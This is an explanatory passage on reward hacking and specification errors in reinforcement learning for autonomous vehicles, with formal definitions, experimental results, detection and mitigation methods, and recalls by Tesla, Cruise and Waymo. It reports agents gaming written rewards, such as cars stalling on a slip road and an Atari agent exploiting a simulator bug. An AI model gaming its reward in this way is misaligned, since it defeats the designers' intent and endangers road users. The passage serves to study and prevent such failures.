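The opposite error, where the map lists 30 but the posted limit is 20, is harder to classify. The car arrives sooner, earns more reward and breaks the law. This is reward hacking by the definition above, although the car does exactly what its designers told it to do. Knox and colleagues object to the term because they think it is unfair to blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function, and they prefer to speak of loopholes. They are right that the agent is not to blame. Designers still need separate words for the error and the behaviour,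 because they can find the error by reading the specification but have to watch a policy to find the behaviour.

### Two formal definitions

Researchers usually call the written reward a *proxy reward*, and the designers' own measure of success, which nobody has fully written down, the *true reward*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_w$ be a policy's expected return under the written reward and $J_t$ its expected return under the true one. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

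$$J_w(\pi) < J_w(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_t(\pi) > J_t(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would look like an improvement but make things worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the written reward counts only the attic, the pair of written and true rewards is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the written reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. The robot gets no reward for cleaning the kitchen, but the written reward never scores one set of rooms above another that the owner values more.

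That holds only while the robot follows fixed plans. Suppose one policy tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen. The written reward gives them 0.5 and 0 points, while the owner would give them 0.5 and 1, so the two rewards are now hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them rates all policies equally.

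One version of the argument starts with an unhackable pair in which neither reward is constant. Some policy is then best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. A weighted coin, tossed at the start of each episode, decides which of these two to follow. For any third policy, one weighting matches its written return and one matches its true return. If these weightings differ, a coin weighted halfway between them beats the third policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. The weightings must therefore agree for every policy, so both rewards rank policies in the same order.

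The theorem also applies when we consider only policies that earn nearly the maximum return under the written reward. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, practically every reward function for driving is hackable. They call the definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. Some of the policy pairs that the written and true rewards rank in opposite orders include policies that training would never find.

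Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that covers only reasonable rewards and real failures. They start from a *base policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A written reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{R_w - J_w(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_w}\cdot\frac{R_t - J_t(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_t}\right] > 0$$

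Here $R_w$ and $R_t$ are the two rewards for a single step, $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_t$ are their standard deviations, and this formula scales returns to per-step averages. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

The definitions disagree in two kinds of case. Suppose the base policy has a true return of 70, the trained policy reaches 75, and the written reward ranks a policy worth 90 below the trained one. Skalse and colleagues would call the rewards hackable, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not call the result hacking, because the trained policy improves on the base. They would call it hacking if the base policy were a more careful driver worth 80. The definitions also disagree when the written reward does not track the goal, as when it is the true reward with its sign reversed. Skalse and colleagues would still call this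 hackable, but Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does not cover it, because nobody would have chosen such a reward as a proxy.

For a team with a misbehaving car, the later definition is more useful because it gives a pass-or-fail test for the policy. But the team has to choose the base policy carefully and defend the choice, and it can apply the definition only after training. It can apply the earlier definition to a written specification before training. The order check of Knox and colleagues, which compares a car that crashes halfway with one that stays parked, is in effect a search for a reversed pair.

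### Hacking a constraint

As Laidlaw and colleagues remark, using constrained training to move a limit out of the reward only shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints.

Suppose a constraint allows a self-driving car to run 10 red lights per 1,000 trips. The designers meant these for emergencies, such as making way for an ambulance, and expected the car to need about 2. Running a light saves time, so the trained policy runs 9.9 per 1,000 trips, nearly all of them to arrive sooner. The policy meets the constraint, and its behavior would be acceptable if the designers were willing to allow 10 for any purpose. Since they aren't, they should stop counting emergencies toward the limit and lower the limit for everything else.

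An agent can also exploit how the program counts violations. Suppose the program counts one violation each time the car crosses a solid line onto the wrong side. A careful car that passes two parked vans and returns to its lane between them has two violations, while a car that crosses once and stays on the wrong side for a kilometre has only one. Counting seconds over the line would correctly rank the second car as worse.

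### The experiments of Pan and colleagues

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) systematically studies when agents exploit such errors. It uses nine faulty rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. The paper sorts the faults into three types. A *misweighted* reward has the right terms in the wrong proportions. A reward with an *ontological* error uses the wrong quantity to measure the right idea, and one with a *scope* error measures it over too small an area or too short a period.

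In the traffic task, the agent sets the acceleration of a few automated cars among simulated human drivers, who go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car ahead. The agent observes the position and speed of each of its cars and of the cars directly in front and behind. The road is either a motorway joined by a slip road or a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. The true goal is short journeys with little acceleration. Pan and colleagues tried four faulty versions of this goal.

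| Written reward | Type of fault | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighted | No |
| Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighted | Yes, suddenly |
| Average speed in place of journey time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |

The main measure of capability was the size of the neural networks, which varied by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand depending on the task. With average speed as the reward, cars controlled by small networks joined the motorway and slowed its traffic a little. Above a certain network size, the cars stopped on the slip road and never merged.

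A car that waits to join a motorway can keep the average speed higher while making the total journey time longer. Suppose ten cars are on the motorway at 25 m/s and one is waiting to join. If it stays where it is, the average speed is 250/11, or 22.7 m/s. If it merges at 20 m/s and the others slow to 22 m/s, the average is 21.8 m/s. Over a 500 m stretch, the eleven cars take about 252 seconds in total if it merges. If it stays put, the ten motorway cars take 200 seconds in total, but a five-minute wait for the eleventh brings that to 500 seconds.

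The true reward fell for five of the nine rewards, abruptly in four cases. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt changes *phase transitions*. They matter for testing because a team that plots the true reward of increasingly large networks may get no warning before the drop. Laidlaw and colleagues later found that, in the merge task, training on average speed made the true reward about 25 times as negative as that of human-like driving.

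Network size is an imperfect measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues also varied three other things, each in one task. In the traffic task, they rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps, and with finer steps the true reward fell while the written reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. In the pandemic task, more testing of the population gave the agent better information, and the true reward tended to fall slightly.

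Whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on what someone has stated as the true reward, and two studies using the same insulin simulator chose different ones. Pan and colleagues trained agents to minimise health risk but treated the treatment's cost as the true objective, from the viewpoint of a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, which counted as a failure. Laidlaw and colleagues instead made patient health the true reward and based the proxy on cost. A team should therefore write down what it wants before it inspects the policy.

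Some Riverraid agents, rewarded for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, exploited the simulator instead of the reward. They found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, also distinguishes systems that game the training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment. For a vehicle, this distinction determines whether the reward file or the simulator file needs correcting.

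Pan and colleagues ran each policy 30 times and correlated its written and true returns. Hacking occurred despite clearly positive correlations, and the correlation was negative only in the merge task with average speed as the reward. Yet for that same task, Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation across individual moments of human-like driving. High average speed goes with short journeys unless a car stops on the slip road. A correlation measured on recorded traffic is therefore weak evidence about a policy that drives in ways the recordings don't contain.

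### Detecting a hacked policy

Designers often can't measure the true reward, so Pan and colleagues also tested whether an automated detector could flag bad policies without it. The detector starts with a trusted policy, usually a small network that people have checked. It runs the unknown policy and measures at regular intervals how differently the trusted one would have acted in the same situation. It then scores the unknown policy by either the mean or the range of these differences. The table shows how often each detector scored a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

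| Task and fault | Policies (problematic) | Mean difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, average speed | 23 (7) | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Both columns use the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A third detector, which used a different distance, did about as well as the mean in the traffic task but worse than guessing in the pandemic task.

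No detector was reliable across tasks, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which to use. The samples are also tiny. Seven problematic and three acceptable policies give only 21 pairs to compare, so the difference between 81.0% and 76.2% is a single pair. One author labelled the policies and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made detection easier than it would be in practice.

A deeper weakness of comparing actions is that small differences can add up. In Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time acts almost like the trusted one at every step, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A better detector would compare the situations that the policies reach. For a car, that means comparing distances, speeds and stopping places as well as steering and braking.

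### Waiting, stalling and drifting

The clearest case in driving is the agents trained with the Roach reward, which waited at green lights because standing at a red one earned the full speed reward. Whether waiting earns more than driving depends on how well the agent drives. Suppose the light is red for 40 seconds and green for 10, and the speed term is worth up to 1 point per second. A car that never moves earns 40 points per 50-second cycle, or 0.8 per second. A half-trained agent that averages 0.6 when it drives on earns more by waiting, while a skilled one that averages 0.95 earns more by going. This would explain why many training runs eventually learned to leave on green. Jaeger and colleagues found that even then, the finished policies slowed down more than usual as they approached green lights, presumably to catch the next red. Their own reward removes this incentive by rewarding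 only route completion.

*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar failure in simulated road users. The model learns from recorded traffic and generates the movements of cars and pedestrians for testing automated vehicles. An engineer can steer it by asking for a higher score on safety, staying on the road, speed or acceleration, although it isn't a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The speed score is a penalty on motion, so a higher score means slower driving.

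In an early version of the model, 76% of the steered road users stalled, moving less than 10 cm per time step, and average speed dropped to 61% of that in the recordings. Most of the stalled ones can't have been moving fast before, or the average would have fallen further. The final version kept 95% of the recorded speed. Yet the early version's control looked excellent, because it responded to speed steering six times as strongly as the final one. Lu and colleagues conclude that scores for steering response need physical checks beside them, and they report the share of stalled road users, the average speed and how often vehicles leave the road. Anyone training or testing a car in simulated traffic should check the same figures, because stalled cars are much easier to avoid than moving ones.

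In the third case, the score covers only a few moments of a trajectory. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, train a driving policy on human ratings. For each scene, raters judged up to three possible trajectories, and the score depends on how close the car's planned path comes to them at 3 and 5 seconds. Between those times, the path can deviate without losing points. The score also uses only the best match, so a policy can specialise in whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to copy.

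For training, they therefore checked the path at each second from 1 to 5 and replaced the best match with a weighted average over all rated trajectories. The weights depend only on the raters' labels, so the policy can't influence them. They then used the original score to compare the versions on 100 held-out driving sequences.

| Training reward | Original score, held-out scenes |
|---|---|
| Original: best match, checked at 3 and 5 s | 7.990 |
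| Best match, checked every second | 7.965 |
| Weighted average, checked at 3 and 5 s | 8.147 |
| Weighted average, checked every second | 8.130 |
| Same, with the weighting tuned | 8.211 |

The weighted average improved the test results and the extra checks did not. But the test still scored paths only at 3 and 5 seconds, so it couldn't detect any reduction in drift between those points. The extra checks may well have reduced it, and measuring the path between the scored points would settle the question. A team that closes a loophole in its training reward also has to close it in its test.

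In some variants of this experiment, the score kept rising on the training scenes while falling on held-out ones. This looks more like ordinary overfitting, although Lu and colleagues call it the standard signature of reward hacking. A policy that exploits a loophole in the score should also score well on new scenes, because the same loophole exists there.

### From a bad trajectory to a diagnosis

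The loophole check of Knox and colleagues compares the written return of a bad trajectory with that of the same trajectory after a minimal correction. With two additions, the comparison also separates the other possible faults:

1. Replay the scene in the training simulator and see whether the policy still misbehaves.
2. If it does, change the recorded trajectory as little as possible until the designers would accept it, and check that the vehicle could physically follow it.
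3. Calculate the written return and every written cost for both versions.
4. Look up the result in the table.

| Result | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The policy behaves well in the training simulator | Changed conditions | Add the new conditions to training, or correct the simulator |
| The corrected version breaks a written limit, or the bad one breaks none although it should | Wrong constraint | Correct the limit, its exceptions or the way the program counts |
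| Both versions meet the limits, and the bad one has the higher return | Wrong reward | Correct the term that pays for the bad behaviour |
| The corrected version meets the limits and has the higher return | Failed optimisation | Change the algorithm, its settings, the starting policy or the shaping |

The cars on the slip road have the wrong reward. Merging lowers the average speed, so correct driving scores lower, and more training would only reinforce the agent's behavior. Rewarding short journeys instead would fix this. The car that obeys a 20 mph limit on a 30 mph road has the wrong constraint, because driving at 30 would break the limit as written. The car that crosses the solid line once and stays there also has the wrong constraint.

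A reward can rank trajectories correctly and still be hard to learn from. Optimisation failed for the agents that stood still under the Roach reward at large batch sizes. They collected points for position and direction, but a moving car could have collected those and the speed reward too. Jaeger and colleagues still solved the problem by changing the reward, because the points for standing in the right place had made standing still a local optimum.

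A failure caused by changed conditions is easy to mistake for one caused by a weak penalty. A car that learned to brake on dry roads brakes too late on wet ones. If it hits something in the rain, raising the collision penalty won't help, because the policy already avoids collisions in every situation it has practised. The car needs training on wet roads and a sensor that measures grip.

The comparison can mislead when the harm is rare. Suppose a car follows 10 m behind another at 20 m/s, and the corrected version keeps a 40 m gap. The tailgating car arrives 1.5 seconds earlier and neither recording contains a crash, so at 1 point per second the tailgating trajectory scores 1.5 points higher. This doesn't prove that the reward is wrong. If tailgating adds one collision per million trips and the crash penalty is 8 million points, it loses an average of 8 points per trip to crashes, so the longer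 gap has the higher expected return under the written reward. The agent probably experienced too few crashes to learn this, and the fault lies in the training. For risky behaviour, designers should therefore compare average returns over many simulated runs.

They should also calculate the returns with and without discounting. If the corrected trajectory has the higher return only without discounting, the discount factor is at fault and the reward terms may be fine.

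The car waiting at the green light shows that a case can have two causes. With the figures above, driving off skilfully earns more reward than waiting, which points to failed optimisation. But waiting earns more than driving off the way the half-trained agent would, which points to a misspecified reward. It makes sense to compare waiting with both versions of driving off and, if the results disagree, to repair the reward first, since a stationary car shouldn't earn points for skipping a green light.

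### Protection against errors nobody has found

The procedure needs a bad trajectory to start from. Several recent methods are designed to prevent reward hacking before the error in the reward is known, and most build on the correlation-based definition.

Laidlaw and colleagues keep the trained policy close to the base policy. They compare how much time the two spend in each situation, a quantity they call the *occupancy measure* $\mu$, and maximise

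$$J_w(\pi) - \sigma_w\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_{\pi}}{\mu_{\text{base}}} - 1\right]$$

The penalty grows quickly when the policy often enters situations that the base policy rarely enters. Suppose human drivers spend 1% of their time stopped on a slip road, and the trained policy spends half its time there and otherwise drives like them. Then $\chi^2$ is about 24, and with a correlation of 0.8, the penalty is about 3 standard deviations of the written reward. The extra stopping increases the penalized return only if it raises the written return by more than that. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true return also rises whenever the gain in written return exceeds the penalty.

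These are their results for the merge task, where values closer to zero are better.

| Training | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| None (human-like base policy) | −2.28 |
| Written reward only | −57.38 |
| Written reward, penalty for different actions | −1.29 |
| Written reward, penalty for different occupancy | −1.15 |
| True reward | −0.93 |

Either penalty prevented the disaster, and penalising differences in occupancy worked only slightly better than penalising differences in actions. The gap was much wider in the insulin task, where the action penalty brought no improvement over the base policy. However, the table shows the best result from a range of penalty strengths, and Laidlaw and colleagues selected it by true reward. Designers normally can't measure true reward, so a team would have to choose the strength with less information and should expect a worse result.

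Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid using the true reward for this choice. They assume only that the true reward has some correlation $\rho$ with the written one under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward consistent with that assumption. In five tasks, including the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, their policies had similar true returns to those of Laidlaw and colleagues and better worst-case returns. The better worst-case returns are expected, since the method optimises for them. The results on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlation levels are more informative, because the advantage in the traffic and pandemic tasks held up there on average.

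Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method undertrained the second network it uses to estimate the difference in occupancy, so its policies still entered situations that the base policy never visits. Training the network more thoroughly reduced this considerably in the traffic task.

One variant of their method treats the reward as a weighted sum of known quantities, such as journey time, acceleration and the gap between cars, and outputs the weights under which a policy would do worst. This helps with diagnosis. For example, a large weight on journey time would show designers who had rewarded average speed that their policy could do badly if journey time matters a lot. The variant lost some of its advantage when the true reward included quantities missing from the list, which is a common form of misspecification.

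*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) changes the reward instead of restraining the policy. It proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward is at least as good as the reference policy, which rules out hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. This guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

All of these methods depend on the base policy in this way, and for cars the obvious choice is a model of human driving. Such a model would have stopped the agents from parking on the slip road. But the German motorway recordings showed that many human drivers follow too closely, and penalizing a car for driving differently from them also discourages it from leaving a longer gap. Designers should keep following distance as a separate constraint and remove rule-breaking drivers from the data before building the base policy.

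## Testing a specification before and after release

To diagnose a fault, designers need a trajectory in which something went wrong, preferably from a test rather than a public road. They can ask outsiders to read the specification, compare its scores with people's judgements, search in simulation for cases where a vehicle breaks a rule, and run progressively larger trials. Once the vehicles are in service, police, schools and regulators often find faults that the tests missed.

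### Review by people who did not write it

Booth and colleagues found that designers often specify a different task from the one they intended. Authors easily read their own intentions into a rule, so the reviewers should be people who had no part in writing it, such as a traffic lawyer, an engineer from another team and someone who knows the local roads.

Designers can test a specification by giving it to reviewers with a description of a scene, but no explanation of what they intended. The reviewers write down what the car ought to do, then work out which behaviour the specification favours. If the two answers differ, either the specification is wrong or a careful reader can misunderstand it.

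Reviewers should also look for rules that can apply at the same moment and require different things. A rulebook with 15 rules, about the number in nuTonomy's production system, has 105 pairs, which a small group can check one by one. A rulebook with 200 rules has 19,900 pairs, so reviewers can start with rules that concern the same object, such as two rules about buses, and leave the rest to an automated search.

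### Measuring agreement with human rankings

The order check of Knox and colleagues compares two trips at a time. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), Muslimani and colleagues extend the idea to a whole set of trips with a measure called the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. People rank the trips, the designers calculate each trip's return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

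$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X$ counts the pairs that only the reward rates as equal, and $Y$ those that only the people rate as equal. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) explains that the result ranges from −1, for complete disagreement, to 1, where the reward matches the human preference on every pair.

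Suppose reviewers rank four outcomes of the 10 km trip from best to worst: arriving in 20 minutes, arriving in 25 minutes, staying parked, and crashing halfway. With 10 points per kilometre and a crash penalty of 150, the scores are 100, 100, 0 and −100. These scores match the reviewers' ranking for five of the six pairs and tie for the two arrivals, so the coefficient is $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5} \approx 0.91$.

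A penalty of 8 million gives the same 0.91 because the order of the four trips doesn't change. To tell the two penalties apart, reviewers have to rank risks as well as single trips. The coefficient allows this because it compares distributions of trips by their average return. For example, they could add a policy that arrives in 20 minutes on 99 trips out of 100 and crashes halfway through the other, and rank it between staying parked and a certain crash.

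| Crash penalty | Four single trips | With the risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 150 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 8,000,000 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 8,000,000, and 1 point lost per minute of driving | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The coefficient tests the discount factor and the reward together. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten decisions per second, even a penalty of 8 million shrinks to almost zero if the crash happens ten minutes into the trip, so the car that crashes scores higher than the one that stays parked.

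Designers can calculate the coefficient before they train an agent. Muslimani and colleagues allow partial rankings, so reviewers can leave out pairs they cannot decide. But every pair counts equally, so a reward that rates a crash above parking can have the same coefficient as one that misjudges a slightly rough stop. Designers should therefore read the list of pairs on which the reward and the reviewers disagree.

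### Searching for scenes that break a rule

*Falsification* is an automated search for a scene in which the vehicle breaks a rule. The designers describe a type of scene and leave some quantities open, such as when a pedestrian steps out. The search program picks values for these quantities, runs the simulation and calculates the robustness score, which is negative if the vehicle broke the rule. It then tries values that should lower the score.

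Suppose the car travels at 30 mph, reacts after half a second and needs 14 m to brake. It covers about 7 m before braking, so it stops in 21 m. If the pedestrian steps out 40 m ahead, the margin is 19 m, and at 30 m it is 9 m. The search keeps reducing the distance, and at 20 m it finds a collision. It would also find one at 5 m, where no driver could stop. The designers therefore need to exclude scenes that start in an irrecoverable state, or at least report them separately.

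Chang and colleagues ran such a search on the scenes in their benchmark. They report the share of rules that an agent broke at least once and the number of different combinations of broken rules. The second figure is useful because a search can return the same failure many times or find several kinds of failure in one type of scene. In one example, the car failed to yield and collided, which broke the rules on both collisions and clearance.

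Such a search shows that a failure is possible but not how often it would happen on the road. It also relies on the written rules, so it cannot detect errors in them. Reviewers should watch a sample of the runs that the program passed.

### Logging violations separately from the return

Tests should record every violation and the rule it broke, because the average return can rise while the car's behaviour becomes unacceptable. Suppose a software update saves 30 seconds per trip, worth 0.5 points, but makes the car pass a stopped school bus once in 1,000 trips, when it never did so before. With a penalty of 100 points each, these violations lower the average return by only 0.1 points per trip, so the update still raises it by 0.4 points.

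For each violation, the log should record the rule, the time and place, the size and duration of the breach, the software version, and whether the run-time filter intervened. It should also record how many times the rule applied, because a violation can be rare per trip but common in the situations the rule covers. For example, if cars illegally passed 10 stopped school buses in 10,000 trips but met only 40 on those trips, they broke the rule a quarter of the time it applied.

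### How many trips a threshold requires

The section on thresholds converted a target of one collision per million kilometres into 5 collisions per million trips of 5 km. To show with 95% confidence that a car meets it, the designers need enough trips that a car exactly at the threshold would have at most a 5% chance of finishing them without a collision:

$$(1-\delta)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\delta)} \approx \frac{3}{\delta}$$

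With $\delta$ = 0.000005, $n$ is about 600,000 trips, or 3 million km. A test that permits some collisions has to be longer.

| Collisions permitted in the test | Trips | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600,000 | 3.0 million km |
| 1 | 950,000 | 4.7 million km |
| 2 | 1,260,000 | 6.3 million km |

The designers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan a test that allows no collisions, see one, and then extend the test to 950,000 trips, a car exactly at the threshold passes nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. Testing one version after another until one passes raises the chance of a pass further, to 23% for five versions that are all exactly at the threshold.

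The shortest test also rejects many safe cars. A car with half the permitted collision rate has only a 22% chance of completing 600,000 trips without a collision, and a car with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. A longer test that permits a few collisions would reject fewer safe cars.

These figures hold only if the trips are independent and resemble those the car will make in service. They also apply to a single version of the software. After an update, designers can reuse the old results only if they can show that the update did not affect the behaviour under test.

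### Reducing the number of trips

**Simulation** can test a car over large numbers of trips without harming anyone, but its results are reliable only if the simulated road users, sensors and tyres behave like real ones. If simulated pedestrians always step back when a car fails to slow down, the measured collision rate will be too low, and running more trips will not correct it. Designers can check the simulator against common events, for instance by comparing how often the car brakes hard in simulation and on the same real roads.

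**Importance sampling** makes dangerous scenes more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. If a scene $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ in the test, the estimated collision rate over $n$ trips is

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{collisions}} \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road on one real trip in 200, and on every simulated trip. Each simulated collision then counts as 1/200 of a collision, and 3,000 simulated trips without a collision provide as much evidence about this danger as 600,000 ordinary trips. If pedestrians actually step out on one trip in 100, the true collision rate is twice the estimate. Other kinds of collision need their own scenes. The method also fails if the test omits a scene that occurs in real traffic, because no weight can correct for a collision that never occurs in the simulator.

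**Near-miss measures** count close approaches instead of collisions. With the earlier limit of 5 close approaches per 1,000 trips, a test of 10,000 trips is enough, and the car passes if it has at most 38 close approaches. That limit is based on a ratio of one collision per 1,000 close approaches. If the new policy's ratio is three times as high, a car that just passes has about three times the permitted collision rate. Measuring the ratio directly would mean waiting for collisions, which near-miss testing is meant to avoid, so designers usually have to estimate it in simulation.

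These methods can be combined, but the result can contain errors from each. For example, a collision risk estimated from near misses in a simulator with extra pedestrians depends on the accuracy of the simulator, the assumed real-world frequency of pedestrians and the assumed ratio of near misses to collisions.

### Staged trials

Testing starts in simulation and moves to a closed track, then to public roads with a safety driver, then to a small driverless service that expands in stages. Before each stage, the designers should write down which violations would stop the trial and how much evidence they need to continue.

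Early stages reveal only frequent faults. A thousand trips without a collision rule out collision rates above about 3 in 1,000 trips, which is 600 times the threshold in the example. For rules that rarely apply, the number of encounters matters more than the number of trips. If the car meets a stopped school bus on one trip in 100, a stage of 3,000 trips includes about 30 such buses. Thirty correct stops rule out only failure rates above about 10%. A trial during the school holidays would not test this rule.

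A test fleet of ten cars, each making 20 trips a day, would need about eight years to complete 600,000 trips. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the driverless fleet of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, at 4,488 vehicles. At the same 20 trips a day, that fleet would need only a week. Rare faults are therefore likely to appear soon after a wide release, when the public is already exposed to them.

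### A rule that Tesla relaxed

In the United States, manufacturers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and a recall remedy can be a software update. The recall reports contain the manufacturer's account of what went wrong. They seldom show whether reinforcement learning was involved, and none of those discussed here does, so they are evidence about specifications and not about learned rewards.

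From October 2020, Tesla deliberately let some cars with a test version of its Full Self-Driving software roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this, including that the function was enabled in the settings, the car had detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

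Tesla's conditions are precise enough to write as a formal rule, but traffic law requires a full stop. A falsification search using Tesla's rule would have found nothing wrong. Counting collisions would not have helped either, because Tesla knew of none after 15 months. Comparing the rule with the law immediately shows the problem. Tesla discussed the function with NHTSA at two meetings in January 2022 and decided the day after the second to disable it in 53,822 vehicles. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, maintained that there were no safety issues (Insurance Journal, 2022).

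Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 Teslas that could drive straight on from a turn-only lane and did not always obey speed limits. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation that covers about 2.9 million vehicles and includes cases of driving through red lights (NHTSA, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). The agency started with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). It also asked Tesla about the "Mad Max" mode, which some drivers said could exceed the speed limit.

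NHTSA told Tesla in a letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), that it would assess whether the software detects signals, signs and lane markings accurately and responds to them appropriately. It is right to separate detection from response, because a car that doesn't detect a red light needs better perception, while a car that detects it and continues may have a faulty specification. A petition described in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools, and offers three videos as evidence. NHTSA opened a review in October 2026 to decide whether to grant the petition.

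### Cruise's response after a collision

Cruise, a robotaxi company, designed its cars to limit further danger after a collision by either pulling over out of traffic or staying where they were, depending on the type of collision. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but still hit the person. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software misclassified this as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and pulled the person forward.

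The immediate fault was misclassifying the collision, but the requirement also seems too weak, because it let a single classification decide whether the car would move. A safer rule would keep the car still until it had established that nobody was underneath or directly in front of it. That rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a minor bump, but this is much less harmful than running someone over.

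The collision revealed the fault. Cruise then searched its driving records and ran extensive simulations of similar situations, which took about three weeks because such situations are rare. It paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, changed the collision-detection software and installed the new version in its supervised test cars first. Cruise reported that the car would have stayed still with the update. The recall covered 950 vehicles.

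### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's cars had one rule to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and another to avoid impeding priority vehicles, which included school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how the two rules conflicted. When a car had stopped or was stopping for a bus, its software could classify the car as impeding the bus. The car would then drive on, because the rule against impeding priority vehicles overrode the rule to stay stopped.

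The rule against impeding priority vehicles existed before the problem appeared. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, and the software then sometimes wrongly classified a car as blocking the bus. The conflict had probably been in the specification all along, without any visible effect. Designers should therefore rerun tests for rule conflicts whenever they change perception or prediction, even if the rules stay the same.

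Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October, and the Austin school district documented 19 violations. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would stop operating at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall.

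Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo gradually updated 3,067 vehicles with software that no longer prioritized moving out of the way over staying stopped. The company decided on a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The violations continued after the recall. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The recall had corrected the ranking of two rules, but a wrong answer from a person could still send the car past the bus. A specification also has to state which limits a remote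 assistant may override and how much evidence an override requires.

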